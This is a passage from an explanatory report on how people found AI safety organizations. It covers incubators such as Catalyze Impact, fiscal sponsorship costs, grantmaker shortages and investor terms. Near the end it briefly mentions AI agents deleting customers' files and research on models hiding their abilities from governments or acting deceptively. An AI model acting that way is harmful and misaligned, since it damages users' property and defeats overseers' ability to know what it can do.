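A rejected applicant who wants to found an organization still has to convince a funder. Funders look for much the same evidence as employers, such as finished research and the opinions of people who know the applicant's work, and also judge whether the applicant can run an organization. Someone who can't give an employer that evidence will often have the same trouble with a funder. Hobbhahn overcame this by doing more research and finding colleagues between his rejections and his grant.

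### Necessity and opportunity

Economists who study ordinary businesses similarly distinguish necessity entrepreneurs, who start a business because they lack a better way to earn a living, from opportunity entrepreneurs, who start one because they see a chance worth taking. The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an international survey, popularized the distinction by asking founders which reason applied to them.

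In *Opportunity versus Necessity Entrepreneurship*, Robert Fairlie and Frank Fossen (2018) used a more objective test, classing founders who were unemployed before starting a business as necessity entrepreneurs and all other founders as opportunity entrepreneurs. They found that when the economy weakens, necessity entrepreneurship rises and opportunity entrepreneurship falls. Opportunity entrepreneurs were also more likely to start businesses aimed at growth.

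These findings partly support both sides of the dispute. A shortage of jobs pushes some people into starting businesses, but the businesses that go on to employ others come more often from people who had a choice.

The test works less well in AI safety, as the founders described above show:

| Founder | Position before founding | Known rejections | Type by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn (Apollo) | MATS fellow | Every employer he applied to | Probably opportunity |
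| Hoogland (Timaeus) | MATS fellow and research assistant | None mentioned | Probably opportunity |
| Murfet (Timaeus) | University mathematician | None mentioned | Opportunity |
| Cadenza's founders | MATS fellows | None mentioned | Probably opportunity |
| Feuillade-Montixi (PRISM Eval) | Contractor for METR | None mentioned | Probably opportunity |
| Larsen (Center for AI Policy) | Employee of a research nonprofit | None mentioned | Opportunity |

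Everyone in the table is an opportunity entrepreneur by this test, even Hobbhahn, because people on fellowships or research grants aren't unemployed in the usual sense. The field has thousands of fellowship places, so almost nobody in it would count as a necessity entrepreneur, however many times they had been rejected. A better question for AI safety founders would be whether they had, or could soon have had, an acceptable offer from an existing organization. Of the founders in the table, only Hobbhahn has come close to answering this fully.

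A person who loses a job can often start an ordinary business, such as cleaning houses or repairing bicycles, with little money and nobody's permission. A research group needs money for salaries and computing power for months before it has anything to show, so somebody must agree to fund it. The shortage of money after FTX's collapse therefore made it harder both to find a job and to start an organization. By late 2026, jobs for beginners were still scarce, but Coefficient Giving was looking for founders to fund. Rejected applicants might now start more organizations than they did in 2023, if funders are willing to back them.

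### What the cases can establish

Even a complete list of founders wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about both how many founders had no job in the field and whether people without jobs are more likely to become founders. Suppose 1,000 people want to work in AI safety but have no job in it, while 200 have a job or a good offer. If 2% of the first group and 5% of the second start organizations, the first group will produce 20 founders and the second 10. Most founders would then come from the first group, but people in the second would be two and a half times as likely to become founders. Hobbhahn's case depends only on there being a reasonable number of good founders among the 1,000. A funder deciding where to search cares more about the two percentages and how well each group's organizations do.

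The histories don't help estimate either percentage. They show that people with secure jobs sometimes leave them to found AI safety organizations, as Murfet, Larsen and Irving did, and that someone rejected by several employers can start a very successful one, as Hobbhahn did. But Hobbhahn had reached final rounds with employers, and he won a place at MATS soon after the rejections. His career is therefore weak evidence about people who never get an interview, and it doesn't show that all of the thousands of rejected applicants could do the same.

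The surplus may matter more for staffing new organizations than for leading them. Hobbhahn had the impression that many people would never start an organization but would quickly join one that somebody else led. The second commenter's friends were waiting for a funded group to join, and another reader of the essay would gladly have left a job and taken a pay cut to work in AI safety. If many people are like them, one capable founder could employ several, whether or not that founder had ever lacked a job.

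## What incubators and fiscal sponsors provide

Hobbhahn started Apollo with a research agenda and seven colleagues. Many people who want to found an organization have neither, and have never hired anyone, written a budget or asked a donor for half a million dollars. Incubators try to supply colleagues and contacts, and fiscal sponsors take over the paperwork.

### How Catalyze Impact's pilot worked

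In late 2023, Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit founded by Alexandra Bos, proposed an incubator for technical research organizations, for reasons similar to Hobbhahn's. It compared the plan to Charity Entrepreneurship's programme, which helps people start new charities.

The plan was for up to 20 people to spend one month online and two in London.

| Item | Planned cost |
|---|---|
| Participants' housing | $149,000 |
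| Participants' stipends | $146,000 |
| Catalyze's own salaries, eight months | $139,000 |
| Office, venues and lunches | $59,000 |
| Travel and administration | $44,000 |
| Guest lecturers | $15,000 |
| Reserve of 15% | $83,000 |
| **Total** | **$635,000** |

This comes to $31,750 per participant, compared with Kidd's figure of $40,800 for an additional MATS fellow. The stipend was about $2,400 a month, which Catalyze itself called quite low.

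Catalyze wrote that it would need at least $260,000 to run even a reduced programme. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and decided to go ahead with an adjusted programme. Kidd had earlier given it $15,000 to cover three months of costs. He knew of nobody else preparing to start such an incubator, and saw many MATS fellows who wanted to found something but had no business experience and knew few possible co-founders. He was also an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and had co-founded the London office where it hoped to hold the programme.

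Catalyze reported in September 2025 that over 200 people had applied. Its call for applications was aimed at researchers or engineers who understood AI safety, generalists with experience of finance, law or running organizations, and people with some of both. Applicants had to have a preliminary plan for a research organization or be willing to join someone who did. Catalyze originally proposed having a panel of experts with differing opinions judge whether each of the more promising plans could lead to useful results and whether it could grow.

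The participants tested one another as co-founders online in November and December 2024, mostly by working on joint projects. This let them find out whether a partner missed deadlines or wanted a different organization before they founded one together. Catalyze was reluctant to save money by admitting fewer people because that would reduce the number of possible pairs. Ten researchers and ten generalists can form 100 pairs, while eight of each can form only 64.

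At the end of the online phase, participants decided whether to stay with their partner, and Catalyze decided whether to bring the pair to London. In its call, Catalyze scheduled the London phase for January. Founders there worked on their organizations and could book time with mentors and advisers or ask for a stipend. Catalyze had warned in its proposal that moving more of the programme online would make it harder to judge co-founders and meet people in the field, but it had much less money than planned.

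The last step was to meet donors and investors. *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, a notice from Catalyze Impact, describes a group of donors who consider three to six proposals in each round and give nonprofits roughly $50,000 to $300,000. Members choose what to fund themselves or let an expert choose for them. An introduction is very useful to someone who knows no donors, but one round can't include all eleven organizations in the pilot.

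### What became of Catalyze's targets

Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of the organizations to raise more than $1 million within a year, and for three in five participants to still be working with a co-founder from the programme four months after it ended. It also hoped for at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years, and wanted more than 80% of graduates to recommend the programme.

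With eleven organizations, the funding target meant that four had to pass $1 million. Catalyze introduced all eleven after the pilot, and most were looking for much less than that:

| Organization | Planned work | Founders named | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards that keep AI under control | 2 | $400,000 |
| Unnamed company | Automate safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
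| TamperSec | Protect AI hardware from tampering | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| More Light | Protect insiders who report on AI companies | 1 | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automate safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Turn research on controlling AI into usable products | 1 | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to context | 1 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Test AI systems that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

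Of these, only TamperSec would have passed $1 million if it had raised everything it asked for. Netholabs, which records the brains of mice to model them, was preparing to sell shares but didn't say how much it wanted to raise. The target could therefore be met only if several founders soon raised much more than they were asking for. A small first grant can be the right amount for testing an idea, so missing the target wouldn't by itself mean the organizations were failing.

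In its 2025 closing report, Catalyze wrote that Luthien had secured nearly $190,000 through the donor circle, Coordinal Research $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. The report came only months after the programme, too early to test the one-year target. Catalyze did not state how many organizations had passed $1 million, either in the report or in its September 2025 job advertisement.

The co-founder target is also hard to check. At least seven of the eleven entries name a single founder, although finding a partner was the main purpose of the online phase. Some of these founders may have had partners they didn't list, and Catalyze evidently let others continue alone. Two of the solo founders, Jacques Thibodeau of the unnamed company and Ronak Mehta of Lyra, planned very similar work and later appeared as the co-founders of Coordinal, so two of the eleven organizations became one. Mehta credited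 Catalyze's matching, mentoring and contacts, and couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without them. This is the clearest published case of the programme producing a partnership.

At the end of the online phase, 66% of participants thought it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the second phase, in London, 85% thought the same of that phase. Selection may explain some of the increase, since London was only for people whom Catalyze wanted to keep and who wanted to stay. Participants estimated that the programme had saved them about 11 months on average. Nobody can observe how long the same founder would have taken alone, and grateful participants who had just met their first donors were likely to overestimate the time saved.

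TamperSec shows how hard it is to credit any one programme. Its founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024, before Catalyze's pilot began, and also had support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Entrepreneurs First. Catalyze may have helped him a great deal without being the reason TamperSec exists.

In September 2025, Catalyze was hiring its second and third employees and intended to run several programmes a year from 2026.

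### Other incubators and how they differ

Seldon Lab runs an AI security accelerator, a programme for companies that already have founders. Seldon Labs, the company behind it, invests in the start-ups it accepts and helps them choose problems, find customers and write safety commitments into their charters.

Halcyon Futures focuses on people with established careers. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, Halcyon's services include seed funding, introductions to co-founders, board members, and help with operations. Halcyon is a nonprofit with an investment fund attached, so it can support either a charity or a company.

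In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Matt Clifford (2024) announced a London programme for defensive technology at Entrepreneurs First, an investor that recruits individuals before they have a company. "Def/acc" is short for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up inventions that protect people from threats such as pandemics, cyberattacks and dangerous AI. Participants had 12 weeks to look for a co-founder and an idea, after which Entrepreneurs First could choose to invest.

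Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, has offered a four-month incubator that accepted people still looking for an idea. Its newer Founders Residency is for people who have already settled on one. Constellation explained that people exploring ideas had plenty of help, and that founders struggled more later, when they had a plan and perhaps some money but not yet the staff and contacts to carry it out.

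Effective Altruism's opportunities listing includes a much shorter option than these or MATS's founding track, BlueDot's five-day Incubator Week.

| Programme | Takes | Length | Money and terms | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze pilot | Researchers and generalists, with or without a co-founder | About three months | Stipend on request; introductions to donors and investors | 11 organizations |
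| Seldon Lab | 5 to 10 start-up teams | About four months | Investment | First batch raised over $10 million |
| Halcyon Futures | Accomplished leaders | No fixed length | Grants or investment | Over 20 organizations |
| Constellation Founders Residency | 3 to 6 teams with a tested plan | Six months | Office and contacts; no grant, no equity | Starts January 2027 |
| Entrepreneurs First, def/acc | Individuals and a few young companies | 12 weeks, then 12 more | Stipend, then investment for equity | TamperSec took part |
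| MATS founding track | Founders, organizers and generalists | 10 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $5,000 a month, housing and meals | First fellows began in September 2026 |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | People with technical skills and an idea | 5 days | Grant of up to $50,000, no equity | 11 companies from three rounds |

The legal form a founder wants often determines which of these programmes makes sense. Under the def/acc terms, Entrepreneurs First paid $125,000 for 8% of a company, which values the whole company at about $1.56 million. It invested another $125,000 for shares to be priced later, on the best terms the company gave the next investors of the same kind. If those investors valued the company at $5 million, the second payment would buy about 2.5% more. Microsoft also offered start-ups in the cohort up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits. A charity couldn't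 accept Entrepreneurs First's investment because it has no shares to sell. A company whose customers would never pay for its safety work would struggle to attract the next investor.

BlueDot took no equity in return for its grant, which it paid in stages. Teams with a strong pitch on the last day received $5,000 immediately and could receive up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress. The best teams could eventually receive $200,000. Someone with no income can test an idea this way without putting off paid work for months, although five days is too short to learn much about a co-founder.

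Constellation expects most of its teams to have raised money elsewhere and can introduce the others to funders who give $250,000 or more. It allows founders to take part in Project Tailwind at the same time, so a team could get its money from Coefficient Giving and its desks and colleagues from Constellation. But the residency requires founders to spend at least three days a week in Berkeley, and Constellation can probably sponsor only a few visas.

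### Whom MATS wants to train as founders

MATS attributed the new track to a shortage of managers. Its *Founding and Field-Building* argued that there were more promising ideas than people to run them, and that available money was growing faster than the field's ability to spend it. Catalyze's argument in 2023 began instead with researchers who had nowhere to work.

Some of the fellows may not found anything. Halcyon's staff, who mentor on the track, want one group of fellows to build products or organizations and another to sort through thousands of people in Halcyon's contact database and match them with companies it supports. They prefer fellows in the second group to have at least five years of relevant experience. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, is looking for generalists to run events or help with communications and operations. This work is useful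 training in management, but MATS will have to count these fellows separately if it wants to know how many organizations the track creates.

Autumn fellows finish on 4 December 2026, and those who get an extension can continue for 6 to 12 months. A later version of the MATS page describes a 12-week programme with more mentors, so MATS seems to want to continue the track even though it has no results yet.

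### What the reported successes are worth

Seldon reported that companies in its first batch had raised a combined total of more than $10 million and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When a reader asked what would have happened without the accelerator, its co-founder Esben Kran claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment. He added that Workshop Labs attributed the success of its funding round to Seldon, and that Seldon had kept a harmful investor away from one company. Kran's answer is his own estimate, but it is more useful than the $10 million figure because it tries to separate Seldon's contribution from what the founders would have raised anyway.

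Halcyon's numbers are larger. In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick, claims that in two years it helped launch over 20 organizations and companies, which raised more than $300 million in follow-on funding. According to Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, the nonprofit made three grants in 2024, totaling $185,000. That excludes the investment fund, but most of the $300 million must have come from others. Accomplished leaders can often raise money on their own, so an incubator that selects them will have impressive totals even if it adds little.

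Several programmes can also count the same founder. MATS and Seldon both list Workshop Labs. The founders of Luthien and Coordinal were MATS graduates before they joined Catalyze, so their organizations may also be among the more than 30 initiatives that MATS attributes to its alumni. The totals for Catalyze, Halcyon, BlueDot and MATS add up to more than 70 new organizations, but the true number is lower if any organization is counted twice.

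A better test would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many founded an organization anyway. Catalyze had more than 200 applicants, which is enough to attempt this, but it has reported only on the people it accepted.

Most of these programmes are still active. Halcyon's staff are mentoring at MATS in 2026, and Constellation has scheduled its residency for 11 January to 2 July 2027. Seldon planned its second batch for January to April 2026. The def/acc cohort seems to have been a one-off, since Clifford now describes it as a programme he ran in 2024. Entrepreneurs First itself is still running. It offers founders a grant while they look for an idea and up to $250,000 once they form a company.

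### How fiscal sponsorship works

Someone who leaves an incubator with a promised grant may still have no legal organization to receive it. In the United States, a new charity can wait months for tax-exempt status, and many foundations prefer to pay an organization that already has it. A fiscal sponsor can accept the money in the meantime.

The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of help for new organizations, lists Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety projects; Beacon, which serves researchers working on catastrophic risks; and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which mostly helps university groups. Anchor Research named a fiscal sponsor in the United States when it left Catalyze's pilot.

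Catalyze nearly became a fiscal sponsor before it settled on incubating organizations. Its early plan was to nominally employ independent researchers once they had funding, while letting them choose their own research.

There are two common arrangements. A project can become part of the sponsor, or it can set up its own organization and receive donations through the sponsor as grants. The contract decides the details, and the law differs between countries, but the responsibilities usually look like this:

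| Question | Project is part of the sponsor | Project has its own organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | The sponsor | The project's organization |
| Who owns software, data and papers? | The sponsor, unless the contract provides otherwise | The project's organization |
| Who is liable if something goes wrong? | Mainly the sponsor | Mainly the project's organization |
| Who controls the donations? | The sponsor's board | The sponsor's board until it pays them out |
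| How does the project leave? | The sponsor transfers its money, property and contracts, and staff sign with a new employer | The two end their agreement and settle what happens to unspent donations |

When a team becomes part of a sponsor, the sponsor's board is legally responsible for what the team does. The board can refuse a risky contract or stop a payment that doesn't fit the sponsor's charitable purpose, even if the team has its own name, logo, website and director.

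Leaving a fiscal sponsor is simplest when the project moves to another charity. A US charity can't give its property to a private company, so a team that wants to become a business may have to buy the software it wrote from the sponsor at a fair price. Ought faced a similar question when it sold its intellectual property to Elicit. Founders who expect to sell a product should agree with the sponsor on who will own the code before anyone writes it.

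Sponsorship can also help a company raise money. Seldon used Manifund as a fiscal sponsor to accept investments from donors. Any profit goes back to the donor's balance on the platform, and the donor can then use it for another project.

### A $400,000 grant to three people

Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money a project receives, often 5% to 10%. Suppose a sponsor charges 8% and a team of three receives $400,000. The other figures below are also assumptions.

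| Use of the grant in the first year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sponsor's fee | $32,000 |
| Three salaries of $90,000 | $270,000 |
| Employer's taxes and benefits, 20% of salaries | $54,000 |
| Computing and travel | $30,000 |
| Left at the end of the year | $14,000 |

The team spends $29,500 a month excluding the fee, so the leftover money would last about two weeks. The whole grant would last 12.9 months at a 5% fee and 12.2 months at 10%, a difference of about three weeks of work. Founders who choose a sponsor by its fee alone can easily lose that much time to slow payments.

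Suppose the same team sets up its own nonprofit instead. It might pay $27,000 in the first year for registration, accountants, payroll and insurance, and one member might spend a tenth of their time on administration, which costs another $10,800. The total would be $37,800, or $5,800 more than the sponsor's fee. This slightly overstates the sponsor's advantage, because sponsored teams still have some paperwork of their own.

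A sponsor's percentage fee rises with the budget. If independence still cost $37,800 a year, sponsorship would be more expensive above an annual budget of $756,000 with a 5% fee, $472,500 with an 8% fee, and $378,000 with a 10% fee. These thresholds are too low for a team that is hiring quickly, because a larger organization also needs more administration, but at some point the fee would pay for a full-time operations manager.

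Sponsorship could also narrow the cost gap in the earlier comparison between twelve teams of four and one organization of 48. Research cost $213,000 per post in the separate teams and $185,000 in the large organization. If an 8% fee replaced each team's accountants, lawyers and insurance and halved its operations work, the small teams' cost would fall to about $201,000 per post. That would close a little under half of the gap while letting the teams keep their separate leaders and research plans.

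### What can go wrong with a sponsor

A sponsored project depends on another organization's finances. If the sponsor runs out of money or closes, the project's donations may be in accounts the founders don't control. A well-run sponsor accounts for each project's money separately, and the law may protect donations given for a particular purpose. Even so, lawyers may need months to establish who is entitled to what.

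A two-month freeze would leave the team of three $59,000 short. The team would miss payroll even if its work were sound and its donors satisfied. All three would also lose their employer at once, which is especially serious for anyone whose visa depends on that employer.

Sponsorship reduces duplicated administration among small groups, but it also exposes each project to the others' problems. A lawsuit over one project can tie up the sponsor's money and staff, and a scandal can make donors avoid all the sponsor's projects.

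Before signing, founders can ask to see the sponsor's accounts and reserves, and ask how quickly it pays bills and how much notice either side must give to end the agreement. The contract should state where unspent money goes if the sponsor closes, and who keeps the software and data. A funder can help by paying in instalments, so that the sponsor never holds more than a few months of the project's money. However, this gives the team less security if the funder changes its mind.

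### Agendas and judgement

Catalyze could introduce a researcher to a good manager, but it relied on participants to arrive with research plans. It thought many of the organizations were fairly likely to fail to have much impact, partly because their plans might prove less useful than expected. When Kidd gave his $15,000, he feared there weren't enough strong researchers to lead many viable organizations right away, and he advised Catalyze to run a small version first to see how good the founders were.

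MATS's claim that ideas are more plentiful than managers seems to conflict with this, but the two claims may apply to different kinds of organizations. Someone can take the idea for a security fellowship from a published list and succeed mainly by running it well. A research group needs a plan that can change after an experiment fails, and its leader can't work out what to try next from a list of promising topics.

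Mentors can help with such decisions, but they don't have much time. One mentor on MATS's founding track promises at least two half-hour meetings a week, or at least ten hours over the ten-week programme. Halcyon schedules 45 minutes every other week, or less than four hours over ten weeks. Both offer extra conversations when fellows need them, and an experienced founder can prevent a serious mistake in a single call. But inexperienced founders often don't notice when they face a decision worth asking about.

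Constellation avoids part of the problem by asking applicants to test their plan with people who know the subject before arriving. A fiscal sponsor gives the least help of this kind, because its staff check whether an expense is lawful and fits the charity's purpose. A team can pass these checks and still spend a year on research that nobody needs.

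## Where the money comes from and what it requires

A new group with a sponsor and a plan still needs funding. In 2023 there was little money for new groups and hardly anyone to hand it out. By late 2026 the field's largest funder had several times as much to give, but it was still short of staff, which makes small grants harder to get.

### 2023: little money and long waits

AI safety lost a large donor when FTX collapsed in 2022. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, some nonprofits were counting on grants promised by the company's charitable arm, the Future Fund, and the bankruptcy also forced some recipients to give money back.

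At Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra was handling technical safety grants alone. Her colleague Peter Favaloro agreed in an undated comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held this funding back for a year or two. He added that when the team went looking for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. If he was right, hiring more grantmakers would have helped but wouldn't have been enough. Open Philanthropy did try to hire, and *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post for the technical safety team, mentions more than 20 openings across the organization's work on global catastrophic risks.

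The Long-Term Future Fund was the other obvious place to ask, but one of its managers expected to favour independent researchers over most new organizations. It was also slow. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant reported emailing twice in four months without an answer, and the fund apologized. It had put some applications on hold, and at least one applicant hadn't heard about this. Three people who plan to leave their jobs together can't easily wait four months for a reply.

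### 2026: more money than grantmakers can handle

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its AI money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

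Other funders were growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, was heading for roughly $350 million in 2026 if the second half of the year matched the first. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give $100 million.

Very few people decide where this money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. Coefficient told applicants in May that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million.

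That expectation puts small groups at a disadvantage. To reach $30 million a year, a grantmaker would have to approve 150 grants of $200,000, or about three a week, but only six grants of $5 million. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* noted that legal risk and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or to other countries cost more to administer. A grantmaker who is short of time therefore has good reason to prefer a large grant to a group that already has an office and a record.

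Coefficient's recent grants fit this pattern. Most of its grants of over $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a payment of $22.7 million in October 2026, a third of the $68 million, so Epoch seems to be receiving the money in yearly instalments.

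Coefficient has also made changes that could help newcomers. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Project Tailwind offers first grants of $200,000 or more. But Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its work.

Some readers doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. One estimated about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each. The reader thought 50 should be plenty, since many groups only need their grants renewed, and company and government staff need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if somebody paid them. The reader objected that almost anyone could belong to that group.

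The reader's ratio is less useful when grantmakers spend months finding someone to found a new organization. It would be a fair test if they mostly reviewed existing ones.

### Scott Alexander's question

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, couldn't see why money would go unspent for lack of staff. He thought five organizations could each use another $10 million well: Apollo, METR, MATS, Palisade and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

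Alexander contrasted Coefficient with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF hires people from the field, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it does harm, SFF should stop.

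Luke Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organization that Coefficient likes might still need money. Hiring more grantmakers would help with only two of them.

| Why a good organization may lack money | Would more grantmakers help? |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer | No |
| It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient's other options | No |
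| Coefficient funded it recently and can't reassess every grantee every few months | Yes |
| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |

Muehlhauser also thought Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because Coefficient could have just approved a large grant. Another reader noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

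Muehlhauser didn't know many of SFF's latest grantees. Many of the others already had Coefficient's support, and he guessed that his four reasons explained a lot of those cases. He knew of specific reasons to doubt some grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. He also said that his team's new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders.

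One reader suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each organization. This would take little effort, and SFF could then fund groups that were only waiting their turn. Another suggested letting more people start by making very small grants and giving the best of them larger budgets.

Muehlhauser's answer works fairly well for the five organizations Alexander named, but less well for a new group, which has no earlier grant to renew and no results to show a busy grantmaker.

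Alexander has since tried to find out how much of the work a formula could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, from October 2026, asked people who know the field to put a value on about 80 AI safety accomplishments. The results might speed up decisions about established groups, but a group that hasn't accomplished anything yet would score zero.

### What the main sources offer

A founder has several other places to apply, and grant sizes vary widely. In 2025, Coefficient's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million, SFF's about $390,000, and those on the Manifund platform about $26,000.

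| Source | Typical size | Speed | What it looks for | First-time founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million on average; new projects can start at $200,000 | 12 days and six weeks for two large grants in 2026, but some applicants may get no answer | A strong record and a plan to reduce catastrophic risk | Yes, if they have done impressive work elsewhere |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $390,000 on average | Several months; applications closed between April and July 2026, with results from September to November | A plan that persuades its temporary evaluators | Yes, though charitable status helps |
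| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | May be slow while the fund reorganizes | A small project or a researcher with a plan | Yes |
| Manifund's regrantors | $26,000 on average across the platform | Sometimes days | A public proposal that one regrantor likes | Yes |
| BlueDot's rapid grants | Small | Fast | A new project or an individual | Yes, they are the main audience |
| Catalyze's seed network | $50,000 to $300,000 | Depends on the next round | A nonprofit proposal among the three to six in a round | Yes |
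| UK AISI and ARIA | Set by each call | Fixed deadlines | Research that fits the call | Possible, but easier with a university or company behind them |
| Venture capital | From $125,000 at Entrepreneurs First to $50 million for Goodfire | Varies | Shares and a route to large revenue | Yes |

ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Like UK AISI, it is a better funder for a team whose research matches a published programme than for one that wants to choose its own direction.

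SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and BlueDot are among the funders most accessible to small projects. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, is similar to SFF but plans to run four rounds a year and make decisions about two months after each deadline. Together, the five expected to give away about $63 million in 2026, roughly 6% of what Coefficient expected to commit. Some of that money comes from the same donors, so the funders are less independent than they appear.

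Charitable status matters most at SFF. In *AI #163* (April 2026), thezvi urged people with projects that needed money to apply there, especially if the project was a registered US charity. A new team without that status can often use a fiscal sponsor.

Other calls open for a few weeks at a time. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to range from $100,000 to $2 million. The foundation expected the first application to take less than an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

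Some offers cover only part of what a group needs. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing and office space, but gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service, for safety research on openly available models. The credits can replace part of a computing budget but can't cover other expenses such as rent.

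Rejection by one funder may be weak evidence of how another will decide. Coefficient Giving tells other donors that it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund. Funders can also stop accepting open applications. Open Philanthropy once invited expressions of interest from anyone, but warned that it might have to pause intake if it lacked the staff to assess them.

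The team of three from the previous section spends $29,500 a month. The largest Long-Term Future Fund grant would keep it going for less than seven months. An average SFF grant would last about thirteen months, but if SFF took five months to answer, the team would spend $147,500 while waiting, or its members would have to keep their other jobs.

Timaeus dealt with this by combining sources. It started with money from Manifund's regrantors and won a larger grant from SFF within months. A small, fast grant can pay for the first results, which then help win a larger grant, but the founder needs a regrantor who can judge the work.

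Small new groups get funding, but much of it comes in amounts that last a few months. A founder without a strong track record may have to apply for funding several times before the team can offer anyone a year's employment.

### What investors expect in return

A company can raise more than these small funds offer, without having to persuade a grantmaker. But its investors need it to become valuable, which affects what it can work on.

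Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups, expects nine to fail and wants $30 million back in total. If the investor bought 20% of the one that succeeds, and that company then sold a 20% stake in new shares in each of three later rounds, the investor would end up with about 10%. The company would have to be worth nearly $300 million for that share to return the full $30 million. A team that earns $2 million a year from careful safety tests might be useful and even profitable, but it would probably disappoint this investor.

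The founders' share shrinks as well. If they give Entrepreneurs First 8% at the start and then go through the same three rounds, they are left with about 47%, or less if they set aside shares for staff. If each share carries one vote, they can no longer win a vote on their own.

Founders with enough bargaining power can avoid this. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But investors were very eager to buy into Anthropic, and three researchers with a prototype can't expect the same terms. Becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't stop investors with enough votes from replacing the directors.

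The need for revenue limits what a company can research. Software that catches an AI agent deleting a customer's files has obvious buyers, but a study of whether future models might hide their abilities from governments has few, even if it matters more. A company can pay for such work out of its profits, but a young one usually has none. On the other hand, customers complain when a product doesn't work, whereas a nonprofit's donors may not notice for years that its work is failing.

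Apollo first operated on donations and now has investors' money. Its monitoring software is closely related to its research on deceptive AI, so the change may have limited its freedom only slightly so far. That freedom will be tested when a promising study and a profitable feature need the same engineers.

Ought made Elicit a separate company and kept the charity. A charity that keeps shares in its company can later spend the gains on other projects, as Ought could. The largest example is OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, which now holds a large stake in the company, expected to give about $250 million in 2026 to make society more resilient to AI. It had two people working on this, so it will find small grants even harder to handle than Coefficient does.

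A new organization can combine philanthropic and private money. Coefficient Giving warns that a grant to a company takes more time and adds complexity, but the funder can pass good proposals to investors who care about safety.

### Who pays the evaluator

AI companies are the natural customers for an organization that tests AI models for danger, but a company that pays for a test and dislikes the result can hire a different evaluator next time. Even an honest evaluator may soften the wording of a report when next year's salaries depend on the client, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

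METR tries to avoid this. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it had not accepted payment from leading AI developers for evaluations. METR also declines gifts made or directed by those companies' employees, according to its donation page. But the companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for both research and evaluations. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

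Free access to a company's systems can also be a source of pressure, because the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. At the same time, Anthropic gave a METR team access to its systems much like an employee's. The team would lose a great deal if that access ended, even though neither paid the other.

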